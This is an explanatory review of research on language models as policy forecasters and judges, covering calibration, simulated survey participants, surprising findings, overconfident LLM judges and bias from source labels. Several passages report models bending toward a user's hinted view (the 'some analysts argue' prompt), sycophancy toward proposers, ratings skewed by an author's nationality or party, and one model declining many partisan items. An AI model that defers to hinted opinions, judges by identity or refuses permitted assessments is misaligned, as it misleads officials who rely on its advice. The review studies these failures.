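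Some of the questions don't concern policies in the usual sense. Two papers supply 594 of Astra's 862 questions. One studies the effects of newspaper subscriptions during Brazil's 2022 elections, and the other studies whether nursing homes respond differently to applicants of different races. Vivalt gives every paper equal weight so that these two don't dominate, but the main result then rests on only 21 papers. Both papers' plans also included pilot findings. The nursing-home plan, for example, gave racial gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points. Without the papers whose plans included pilot findings, Astra's mean squared error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of the remaining papers, so the pilots don't explain its advantage.

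Much of the error comes from a few papers with large misses. Astra's mean squared error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 whichever paper is left out, so the result doesn't depend on any single paper. But an official deciding on one policy could be relying on a prediction that is badly wrong, particularly if the policy's effect would surprise most people.

The models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans, but only 1,459 passed the matching and quality checks. Most of the rest had no clear counterpart in the finished paper, so nobody knows how good forecasts for those outcomes would have been. Vivalt also favoured detailed plans, and the models tended to do better on longer ones, which give them much more information than a minister's two-line idea would.

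Some results may have reached the models before being officially released. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, excluded the affected papers, and asked the models whether they recalled any results. They recalled some from the excluded papers but none from the 39 papers kept. Astra still beat the average of the others when the 10 papers it forecast best were removed. Leaked results are therefore unlikely to explain Astra's overall performance.

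The study didn't put the same questions to people, so it can't show whether a ministry should prefer Astra to its own analysts. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examines 53,298 forecasts that people made about other studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform. People overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to the result. More confident people were less accurate, so confidence may be a worse guide to accuracy in human forecasts than in the models' ranges. According to the platform, averaging several people's forecasts and shrinking them towards realistic values helps. An official could do the same with analysts' estimates to compare them more fairly with a model's.

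Even an accurate forecast isn't enough to decide whether to adopt a policy. An extra 0.1 SD in taking HIV medicine may matter far more than an extra 0.1 SD in following the news, and neither number includes the cost or who pays it. Two officials who accept the same forecasts could also fund different programmes because they differ in their attitudes to risk. Vivalt picked the most promising tenth of the questions, first by the average forecast and then by the optimistic end of the range, and between 21% and 40% of the picks changed, depending on the model.

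### Simulating the people instead

Vivalt's models forecast a trial's effect directly from its plan. Other researchers have a model play the participants, a method described in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026). The model receives a profile, such as a 39-year-old college-educated American man who leans right on social issues, and answers a survey as that person. If the real person was in the treatment group, the prompt also includes the message he read. After collecting thousands of answers, the researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's to estimate the effect. Because the model never has to state an effect, it may not use what it learned in training about similar trials, including that many of them had little effect.

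Users often check a simulation by comparing its answers with those of real people, but a simulation can give similar answers and still predict the wrong effect. Suppose support for a policy is 60 out of 100 in the real control group and 62 among people who read a message, an effect of +2. A simulation that gives 45 and 47 gets the effect right, even though both answers are 15 points too low. One that gives 61 and 58 is off by only 1 and 4 points, but it wrongly predicts that the message lowers support.

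Li and Ji tested whether language models that simulate people's survey answers accurately also estimate the effects of interventions accurately. They used an experiment on 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behaviour, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The simulated answers of three small language models were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, slightly worse than the 23 to 24 points for two standard statistical models. The language models' estimates of the effects were off by around 9 points, about twice the statistical models' error of 4.4. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effects was only 0.10.

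Instructions that made the simulated answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models real answers from six similar people, the simulated answers came closest to the real ones, but the error in the estimated effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points on an environmental task scored in trees planted.

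The models also overstated the link between belief and action. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated at 0.11 with scores on the tree task, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation. An official who used such a simulation to test an energy-saving campaign might see attitudes improve and wrongly expect bills to fall.

Li and Ji tested only small, older models, and only on climate topics. Their results undermine a common way of validating simulations but don't conflict with Vivalt's, because Vivalt compared forecast effects with measured effects.

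In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions of the experiments' effects were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, including for studies that were not public when its training data ended. But it overestimated the size of the effects.

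*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed 156 comparisons from those experiments. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effects, but their mean squared error was only 10% lower than if it had always predicted zero. Scaling the predictions by a factor learned from the other studies increased that reduction to 66%. A simulation like this could help an office choose which of five letters to test, but the office would need results from past trials before it could use the predicted effect sizes in a cost-benefit calculation.

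It would also need a separate correction for each model. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, simulate people who learn how widely others share their concern about climate change. This information changed people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 SD in the real experiments, but by only 0.065 SD in the simulation. A correction that shrinks GPT-4's exaggerated effects would therefore have made Sonnet's estimate worse.

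## Policies whose effects surprise people, and confident wrong answers

Advice about a policy is most valuable when the policy would do something that officials don't expect. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested language models on such cases, using 40 findings from economics and social science, most of them about public policies. Each finding rests on at least one peer-reviewed study that used a credible method, such as a randomised trial, to separate the policy's effect from other changes. The studies are prominent enough that they were probably in the models' training data, whereas Vivalt scored each model only on results released after its training cut-off.

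Yanjie He sorted the findings by whether an informed layperson would expect them. Thirteen are obvious, such as the effect of California's 1988 tobacco control programme. Six are ambiguous, such as the effect of the 1996 US welfare reform on employment, which could have gone either way. The other 21 are counter-intuitive, because the evidence contradicts what a layperson would expect. Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, which gave 8,000 answers.

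### The daycare fine

One counter-intuitive finding comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. At six randomly chosen centres, the researchers introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Average weekly late pickups per centre rose from 8 to 16 while the fine applied and stayed high after it ended. At the four centres without a fine, the average went from 10 to 9.

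One explanation is that parents had felt a duty to be punctual and now felt they were paying for a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them. Lateness rose again in a follow-up at ten centres, which the two economists describe in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). They don't claim that every fine works this way, and they expect that a very large one would stop lateness.

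The models had to predict how lateness would have changed if the centres had *not* introduced the fine. The correct answer was "decrease", because the fine had raised lateness, but only 39% of the models' answers matched it. A model will answer "increase" if it gives the fine's actual effect without reversing the direction, or if it starts from the assumption that fines deter people. "No significant change" also counted as wrong, although it fairly describes what happened at the four centres that had no fine.

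The same problem affects the easy cases. Without California's tobacco programme, people would have smoked more, so the right answer is "increase". A model that answers "decrease" has probably described what the programme did, rather than concluded that it encouraged smoking. Across the questions where "increase" was right, 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". Yanjie He attributes this to mistaken intuitions, but the same pattern would appear if models gave the policy's effect without reversing it. Asking directly whether the fine raised or lowered lateness would have distinguished between the two explanations.

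### Accuracy by model and prompt

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 96.3% of the questions correctly, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 79.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 74.7%. GPT-4.1 came last with 67.6%. These figures overstate how good the models were, because 14 of the 40 questions asked only for a yes or a no, and the right answer was always "no". The models got 98.7% of these right, but a program that always printed "no" would have got them all right.

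The other 26 questions were two-sided, so the model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. GPT-5.2 still scored 94.3% on these. GPT-4.1 scored 51.7%, slightly less than the 54% it would have scored by answering "decrease" every time.

The prompt affected accuracy about as much as the model did. The table shows accuracy on the two-sided questions, averaged over the four models. The last column is calculated from the other two.

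| Prompt | All 26 questions | 8 counter-intuitive | 18 obvious or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% | 73% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3% | 64.7% | 48% |
| Think step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% | 97% |
| List causes and confounders, then predict | 94.0% | 85.0% | 98% |
| Some analysts see no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% | 31% |

The models were less accurate when given an expert's role than when asked a plain question. About 65% of the errors under the expert prompt were answers of "no significant change", so the role seems to have made the models more cautious. That answer was never correct for a two-sided question, so caution could only lower accuracy. The role might help on policies that have no effect, but the test can't show whether it does.

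The last prompt lowered accuracy the most, to 34.2%, about what random choice among three answers would give. Yanjie He calls this prompt a fictitious analyst consensus, though the actual wording was milder. It said that "some analysts argue" the policy had no meaningful effect, and asked whether the model agreed. Part of the fall may come from the form of the request, which also asked whether the outcome would have been "essentially the same" before requiring the model to choose an increase, a decrease or no change. Even so, officials often write requests like this. Someone who mentions that the finance department expects a congestion charge to have no effect, and then asks what the model thinks, may get the finance department's view back. Asking for the model's view before mentioning anyone else's avoids the problem.

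### Whether surprise explains the errors

On two-sided questions, the models got 68.2% of the obvious cases right and 69% of the counter-intuitive ones. GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on the counter-intuitive cases than on two-sided questions as a whole. Only GPT-4.1 scored lower on them, at 43.2%. Yanjie He concludes that the models rely on quick intuitions, which step-by-step reasoning only partly overrides. If that were the main cause of their errors, they should have done much better on the obvious cases.

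Although the averages are similar, the prompts affected accuracy most on the obvious and ambiguous cases. The expert role and the sceptical analysts lowered it most on those cases, and step-by-step reasoning raised it most. With step-by-step reasoning, the models got about 97% of them right, compared with 84% of the counter-intuitive ones. This is the best evidence that surprise makes a policy harder to judge, but it rests on only eight counter-intuitive cases. Complete failure on one of the eight would lower the average by 12.5 points, nearly the whole gap.

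Another argument for the importance of surprise comes from a statistical model that gives each case its own level of difficulty. Yanjie He calculates how much of the variation in correctness lies between cases:

share between cases = 6.706 ÷ (6.706 + 3.290) ≈ 0.67

Here 6.706 is the estimated variance in difficulty between cases, and 3.290 is the variance that this type of model assumes within a case. The calculation had already adjusted for whether each case was obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive, so the 67% is variation that those categories don't explain. Some of it must come from the difference between the easy yes/no questions and the two-sided ones. The paper nevertheless takes the result as a sign that intuitiveness matters more than the choice of model or prompt.

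Accuracy varied greatly among the counter-intuitive cases. The daycare fine and US right-to-carry laws, which let most adults carry a concealed gun, had the lowest accuracy of all cases, at 39% and 38%. The other six counter-intuitive cases with two-sided questions averaged 79%, well above the obvious cases.

People also differ about what is surprising. Three annotators, with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine, predicted the 40 findings without seeing the answers. Each got between 63% and 65% right, and their predictions agreed at a kappa of only 0.32. For example, the test counts an increase in violent crime from right-to-carry laws as counter-intuitive because armed citizens might deter criminals, but many people would expect more guns to lead to more shootings.

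Researchers dispute that finding too. VerBruggen's *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?* (2022), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, traces the argument to a 1997 study in which the laws appeared to cut murders by nearly 8%. Later studies more often found increases in crime, but VerBruggen points to many recent ones that found no measurable effect and considers the question unresolved. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reports supportive evidence that the laws increase firearm violence. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public*, most research finds that looser rules on concealed carrying raise violent crime, but that research mostly doesn't separate laws that require a permit from those that don't. The reference answer probably has better evidence, but the test would mark a model wrong for answering "no significant change",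 a position some researchers hold.

Even allowing for these objections, the test shows that older models often give wrong answers about published policy findings when the question requires them to reverse an effect or includes a misleading hint. Asking the models to explain the mechanism before giving a verdict removes most of these errors. The test gives much weaker evidence that models fail *because* a finding is surprising.

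### Repeated runs as a check

An official who doubts an answer gains little by asking again. In Yanjie He's data, taking the most common of the ten answers to each question raised accuracy from 79.6% to 80.5% overall, and from 69% to 71.9% on the counter-intuitive two-sided questions. When a model was wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer each time. A majority vote helped in Yagubyan's comparisons, but it can't correct an error that the model keeps repeating.

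Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how misleading this kind of agreement can be. They gave 14 model judges pairs of answers from JudgeBench, in which one answer is objectively better. In one condition, each judge stated its confidence along with its verdict. In another, it judged each pair ten times, and its confidence was the share of runs that backed the majority verdict. If nine of the ten runs chose the first answer, its confidence was 90%.

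The researchers compared confidence with accuracy using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of verdicts at each confidence level. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 more with 70% confidence and gets 70% right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points. GPT-4o's error was 39 points when the model stated its confidence and 47 when confidence was based on how often its answers agreed across repeated runs, so agreement was a worse guide to correctness than stated confidence.

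GPT-4o was right on only 49.7% of the pairs in the first condition. The more accurate judges were also better calibrated. Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, was right 77.4% of the time with a calibration error of 12 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 64.3% of the time with an error of 18. The scoring may exaggerate the gaps, because Tian and colleagues may have counted inconsistent or unusable answers as errors. That could explain why one small model was right only 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and why Llama 3.3 70B scored 42%, compared with 66% when Norman and colleagues tested it on JudgeBench.

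### Stated confidence in newer models

Newer models aren't reliably better at stating their confidence as judges. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested ten leading models by having them decide whether claims were faithful to their sources and state their confidence from 0 to 100. A policy office might use a model the same way to check a briefing against the reports it cites. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points for the oldest and newest general-purpose model tested from each company. The last column shows the error when the prompt also warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and had it argue both sides before deciding.

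| Company | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, with warning and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 8.0 | GPT-5.4: 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 8.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 17.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 13.1 | 11.2 |

Under the ordinary prompt, the average error was 11.3 points for the five older models and 11.0 for the five newer ones. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning, and the debate alone barely changed the error. Together, the warning and the debate lowered the older models' accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and raised the newer models' accuracy by 0.7. An office can therefore add such a warning to its requests with little loss of accuracy, but it should still compare the judge's stated confidence with how often it is right.

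The confidence of models released in mid-2026 matches their accuracy on some tasks but not on others. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy when it judged whether portraits were real. Some models tested a month earlier had been overconfident by up to 29 points. But in the question-answering test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers with about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. On the same test, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested tasks closer to policy work. It compared models' confidence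 with human labels on 14 social science measures and found consistent mismatches.

Asking a model to choose its own best prospects may make overconfidence worse, because selecting high estimates tends to select those that are too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, though it tended to give higher chances to the problems it did settle. If a ministry asks a model for the ten most promising of a hundred ideas, the ranking may be useful even when the predicted success rates are inflated.

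At least one older model, GPT-4o, has particular trouble with policies that have no effect. *EconCausal* (2025) tested it on the direction of effects in economics and finance. Its confidence was much less accurate for findings of no effect or mixed effects than for increases and decreases. When the researchers removed the context that a question depended on, GPT-4o answered "unknown" less than 10% of the time.

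### Why forecasts of new trials looked better calibrated

These results seem to conflict with Vivalt's, where most models' 80% ranges contained about 80% of the results. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models that gave well-calibrated ranges but got 38% of Yanjie He's two-sided questions wrong. It also tied for the best score among the 15 models that *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested on 200 general questions.

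The way the researchers asked explains part of this. Yanjie He never asked for a confidence level, so the test shows how often and how consistently the models were wrong but doesn't directly measure their calibration. A model that had to answer "increase" or "decrease" couldn't express that it was only 60% sure. The models Vivalt tested could express such doubt by giving ranges, and their instructions told them to allow for it. In most cases they also had the highest reasoning setting available. An official can also let a model express doubt by asking how likely a policy is to raise an outcome, lower it or leave it unchanged, instead of asking which will happen.

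The two tests also drew on different policies. Vivalt included trials whose plans and results met certain conditions, regardless of what the trials found, while Yanjie He deliberately collected findings that contradict expectations. A model can be well calibrated on an ordinary mix of policies and still fail repeatedly on the surprising ones. If one policy in ten has a surprising effect, a model's ranges can miss all of those effects and still contain 80% of all results, as long as they contain 89% of the rest.

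## The same text judged by another model or under another name

Asking the same model again rarely exposes a mistake, so an official might ask a different model instead. Carvão and colleagues at Harvard had six commercial models score AI laws using the same rubric, which covers five goals: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety. Each goal has six or seven lines with different weights. Privacy, for example, counts for 20% of the civil rights score and transparency for 10%. A line gets 0 if the law doesn't address the subject, 50 for moderate, explicit coverage, and 100 if the subject is a central focus with enforceable duties.

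The table shows some of the scores, rounded to whole numbers, for the AI part of the 2026 US defence authorization act and for the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat rivals and users. The last row gives the researchers' own measure, which compares texts by subject.

| Judge | EU act: antitrust | EU act: civil rights | EU act: safety | US act: national security | US act: safety | US act: industrial policy |
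|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79 | 29 | 28 | 56 | 46 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 | 33 | 13 | 63 | 44 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 54 | 25 | 71 | 55 | 48 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 60 | 14 | 59 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 78 | 55 | 0 | 39 | 34 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 45 | 11 | 64 | 44 | 34 |
| Text-similarity measure | 50 | 46 | 44 | 60 | 53 | 56 |

All six models gave the EU act its highest score for antitrust and the US act its highest for national security. They also agreed on the main goal of the other three laws in the comparison, but disagreed about everything else. If a parliament's staff sent civil rights lawyers every law that scored at least 50 for civil rights, the lawyers would get the EU act if the judge was Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek, but not if it was GPT-5.2, Claude or Kimi.

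Adding or subtracting a constant for each model would not fix this, because Grok's civil rights score for the EU act is twice GPT-5.2's, while its safety score for the US act is less than half of GPT-5.2's. An office that used a different model for each law could easily mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the laws.

Some of the spread may come from faulty arithmetic. The prompt asked each model to calculate the weighted totals itself, and Claude's exact civil rights score for the EU act was 33.33. The rubric's weights are all multiples of 5%, so whole-number scores can only give totals in multiples of 0.05, such as 33.30 or 33.35. Six scores that add up to 200 have an unweighted average of 33.33, so Claude probably ignored the weights. An office can avoid this by asking the model only for the line scores and calculating the totals in a spreadsheet. Some of the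 spread may also be chance, since Carvão and colleagues report only one score per model for each goal.

### Whether commercial models flatten a law

Carvão and colleagues draw a different lesson from the scores. They argue that commercial models flatten a law into its headline topic, while their own measure picks up its other aims as well. That measure uses an embedding model, which turns a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. If *a* is the list for a passage of the law and *b* is the list for a line of the rubric, then:

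similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top half multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom half corrects for the overall size of the numbers. The program cuts each law into 200-word passages and, for each line of the rubric, keeps the score of the most similar passage.

This method detects whether a law has a passage on a subject. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't detect whether the passage promotes something, restricts it or grants an exemption. "Small firms must report serious incidents" and "small firms need not report serious incidents" would probably get similar scores, although only the first creates a duty. The commercial models were instructed to look for enforceable duties, so they were judging something different.

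Most of the measure's scores for individual lines also fall within a narrow part of its scale, between 40 and 65, partly because embedding models can compress the range. The Sherman Act, the 1890 law on which US antitrust policy rests, scores 41.15 for antitrust and 40.71 for national security. Because the measure barely separates the two subjects in that law, it gives little reason to distrust a model that finds a large difference between them in another. The data may also contain errors, since three different documents have identical scores on all six national security lines. The measure is still of some use, because 73 of 91 policies scored highest in the category where the researchers had placed them.

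The examples in the paper don't support the claim about flattening very well either. Carvão and colleagues say that their measure captures the EU act's secondary provisions on interoperability, data access and market structure, and that the commercial models miss them. But the antitrust rubric includes all three subjects, so a high antitrust score already reflects them. The models also gave the act between 29 and 60 for civil rights, so they hardly treated it as being about a single topic. The paper says DeepSeek reduces the US act to one dimension, but DeepSeek gave it 39 for national security and 34 for safety.

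The models' sharper scores may well be better than the measure's. The EU act doesn't fund research, train workers or build chip factories, so 0 to 4 for industrial policy looks more sensible than 39.

However, the models may have seen only part of the EU act. The prompt had room for 35,000 characters of law, or roughly 5,500 words, and the act is several times longer, with a long preamble before the first article. If the researchers cut the text at that limit, a low score could mean that the relevant article was missing from the prompt. Lawyers could settle the question by scoring the same laws line by line. The study's 24 experts commented on the rubric and helped choose the laws, but their own scores would have been a much better reference standard.

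### When the choice of model changes a finding

Differences between models matter more when their scores are used to evaluate a policy. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) reanalysed a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 US elementary schools. Based on trained people's marking of the pupils' essays, the programme improved social studies writing by 0.44 standard deviations. When Yang and Wang had eight language models mark the same essays with the same rubric, the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model.

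If an education ministry funds programmes with an effect of at least 0.30, its choice of model could decide whether this one gets any money. Averaging the models' estimates wouldn't have recovered the original result, because all eight were below it. Choosing the model that agreed best with the human markers wouldn't have recovered it either. Its marks had a correlation of 0.73 with theirs but produced a fairly small effect, while the model with the largest effect had a correlation of 0.65. A model can rank most essays roughly correctly and still mark those from the treatment group slightly too low, which shrinks the estimated effect.

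In a second reanalysis, the choice of model changed the direction of a finding. The original study found that Russian state television tended to link officials with good economic news. Results from some models matched this, but results from others suggested that the broadcaster was more likely to blame officials for bad news.

Even when the text and the type of model stay the same, the way an office uses the model affects the result. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes a Cambridge study by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, who wanted to find the main themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI. They compared four methods:

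- Five experts read the documents and labelled passages by hand.
- A statistical program grouped words that tend to occur together and produced 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them.
- A customised version of GPT-4 followed a written protocol in a chat window. It produced 713 labels, each with a quotation, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes.
- A script sent each document to a GPT model separately. It produced 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which two further rounds of merging reduced to nine.

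All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security. The experts noticed unstated assumptions and relationships that the models missed, while the chat method gave the best balance of depth and coverage. But Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods. Even with the script, which looks the most automatic, the researchers had to decide which of its 57 themes belonged together, and different merging rules would have given a different list.

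That conclusion holds for an open-ended task like "find the themes". A narrower task can be tested technically. If a department wants every passage that proposes a new regulator, it can have two people mark those passages in a sample and count how many each method finds. It would still have to decide how much a missed passage matters compared with the time needed for more reading.

### The author's nationality

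Changing the author's name is a cleaner test than changing the model, because the text and the judge both stay the same. The largest such experiment is in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, health care systems and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800 statements. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition had no source label, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the US, or a language model.

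When the texts had no label, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge. This is less impressive than it sounds because the instructions asked the writers for the position they thought was right, so the judges were mostly reading moderate opinions like those they might have written themselves.

All four models agreed less with statements when the label said that the author was "a person from China". For DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, agreement fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points across all topics. On international politics it fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points could have been chance. The label had no visible effect on environmental topics, and it slightly increased DeepSeek's agreement with statements on the war in Gaza.

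The differences are much larger in some individual examples. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 gave a statement supporting universal, publicly funded health care 95% when it came from "a person" but 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't match the American system.

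These explanations suggest more than simple hostility to Chinese or American authors. Germani and Spitale think the models assumed that people agree with their government and then judged the text from that assumed point of view. The wording of the request may have encouraged this. The models had to rate their agreement with a text "written by a person from China", and a score of zero makes some sense if a model instead rated how likely such a person would be to say this. An official who asks how strong an argument is might see a smaller effect.

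### Policy arguments under different letterheads

Newer models' ratings of a policy argument's strength still depend on its named source. Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) summarises an experiment he preregistered. It used six short texts, two taking opposing positions on each of three subjects, which were US AI policy, Switzerland's nuclear power and Germany's debt brake (a constitutional limit on government borrowing). Each model rated the strength of the texts from 0 to 1, seeing them under different organisations' names in separate requests. The study collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and a specialised evaluation system.

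The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. The organisations were CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and the College Republicans, a conservative student group.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The effect of the name depended on what the text argued. The difference between the two names was −0.280 for the first text and only 0.021 for the second. Loi measures this effect by subtracting the second difference from the first, which gives −0.301. A general preference for one organisation would have produced about the same difference in both rows, and if one text were just better, it would have scored higher by the same amount under both names.

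Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each also showed effects of this kind larger than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o, the oldest of the chat models, stayed below 0.05 on every pair Loi tested with it. An office therefore can't count on a newer model to solve the problem, although GPT-4o might still show larger effects on other pairs.

Because the experiment didn't include ratings without a name, it can't show whether GPT-6 Sol lowered its rating of the national security argument for CODEPINK or raised it for the College Republicans. The model's written assessment included doubt that CODEPINK would have made such an argument. That doubt was reasonable, since the same text appeared under both names, but misattributing the argument doesn't make it weaker.

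Loi's earlier, exploratory tests also show the opposite reaction. Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping the debt brake at 0.65 without a name. The rating fell to 0.60 when the supposed author was Saskia Esken of the Social Democrats, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's support for public investment. In another test, an argument for *reforming* the debt brake rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because the model treated the unexpected position as a sign of a strong case. A think tank that argues against its usual position therefore can't know whether its name will raise or lower the rating. Each test used a single conversation, so earlier ratings may have influenced later ones, and in eight of the 26 tests the ratings never changed.

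### Party endorsements

A party's endorsement of a bill can change both people's support for it and their view of the arguments. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four experiments on this effect with ten language models, most of them small or old. Some of the material concerned real US legislation, including the 2007 energy act and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. In the original studies, participants moved towards their party's position when the researchers emphasised party loyalty or conflict.

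The models didn't follow the same pattern as people. Across the conditions of each experiment, Kendall's tau between the models' average responses and people's ranged from −0.26 to 0.53. The models had no party of their own to be loyal to, but the party labels may still have affected their responses. The correlations measure whether a model reacted to the same conditions as people did, not how much an endorsement changed its responses. For example, a model that always marked down Republican bills could have a low correlation.

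Pate and colleagues found two other problems. Changes in the information could affect whether a model gave an opinion, and Claude 4.5 Haiku answered too rarely for the researchers to analyse its results in any of the four experiments. A comparison of bills would be unfair if the model refused to assess the more partisan ones. The models' ratings of the arguments for and against a policy also sometimes did not match their support for it. If a model rates the opposing arguments as stronger but still supports the bill, an official has reason to ask what else the verdict depends on.

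A more direct test would show a model the same bill with and without the party's name. *Polistemics* (2026), which tests how models handle political information in Germany and the Netherlands, includes such a comparison, using anonymous labels in place of party names.

### Wording, order and the user's own proposal

An author can also describe the same policy in different words, for example by writing that a congestion charge would remove 15% of car trips or that 85% would remain. A consistent judge should reach the same verdict either way. People's choices can change depending on whether an outcome is described as a gain or a loss. Germani and Spitale cite work by Lior and colleagues that found similar framing effects in language models.

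The effect of loaded terms is harder to assess than the effect of stating one number in two ways. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) puts matched questions to ten models on ten disputed topics in the US, the UK and Australia. One version might use "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". In another set of questions, the introduction stresses either pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth. The study notes that such terms aren't exact synonyms and that the different introductions supply different assumptions. A change of verdict after "illegal immigrants" is good evidence of sensitivity to wording, but a change after a paragraph about crowded hospitals may only mean that the model used the information it was given.

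The amount of detail a model is given about a proposal can also affect its judgment. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine leading models the official texts of Swiss referendum proposals in four languages, in versions ranging from only a summary to a fuller text with both sides' arguments. The study concludes that a model's apparent political bias depends on the test used to measure it, so a model's answers to an abstract questionnaire may be a poor guide to how it will judge an actual bill.

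The order of two options is easier to deal with, because it should never matter. An office can ask a model for the probability that each option is better, swap the options, ask again and average the results. Suppose the model gives option A a 60% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 35% when B comes first. The average is 47.5%, which is close to a tie, although either answer alone would have produced a winner. Some of the shifts Baig and colleagues found with AI safety proposals were large enough to create a false winner in this way.

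Models may also flatter the person who submits a proposal. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user seems to want. Germani and Spitale tested a related bias by telling each model that it had written the statements itself. Agreement fell slightly in three models and rose slightly in o3-mini, so the models didn't generally favour work attributed to them. But this is weak evidence about how they treat a user's work, because a model can disagree with its own statement without disappointing the user.

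Loi distinguishes between changing a judgment because of a new reason and changing it because of social pressure. Telling a model "I wrote this" gives it no new reason to think that a proposal is good. An official can submit the same proposal in three separate conversations, once as their own work, once as another department's and once with no author, and see whether the score changes. An official who wants a judgment unaffected by authorship should use the version with no author.

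### When the author's name is evidence

Loi argues against a general rule of removing every name and treating any effect of a label as bias. If a reader can check everything in a text, as with a mathematical proof, the author's identity adds nothing. But policy papers contain many claims that a reader can't check, such as an unpublished cost estimate or a report of what bus drivers told the author. For those claims, it is reasonable to ask whether the author has the relevant expertise and whether they benefit from being believed.

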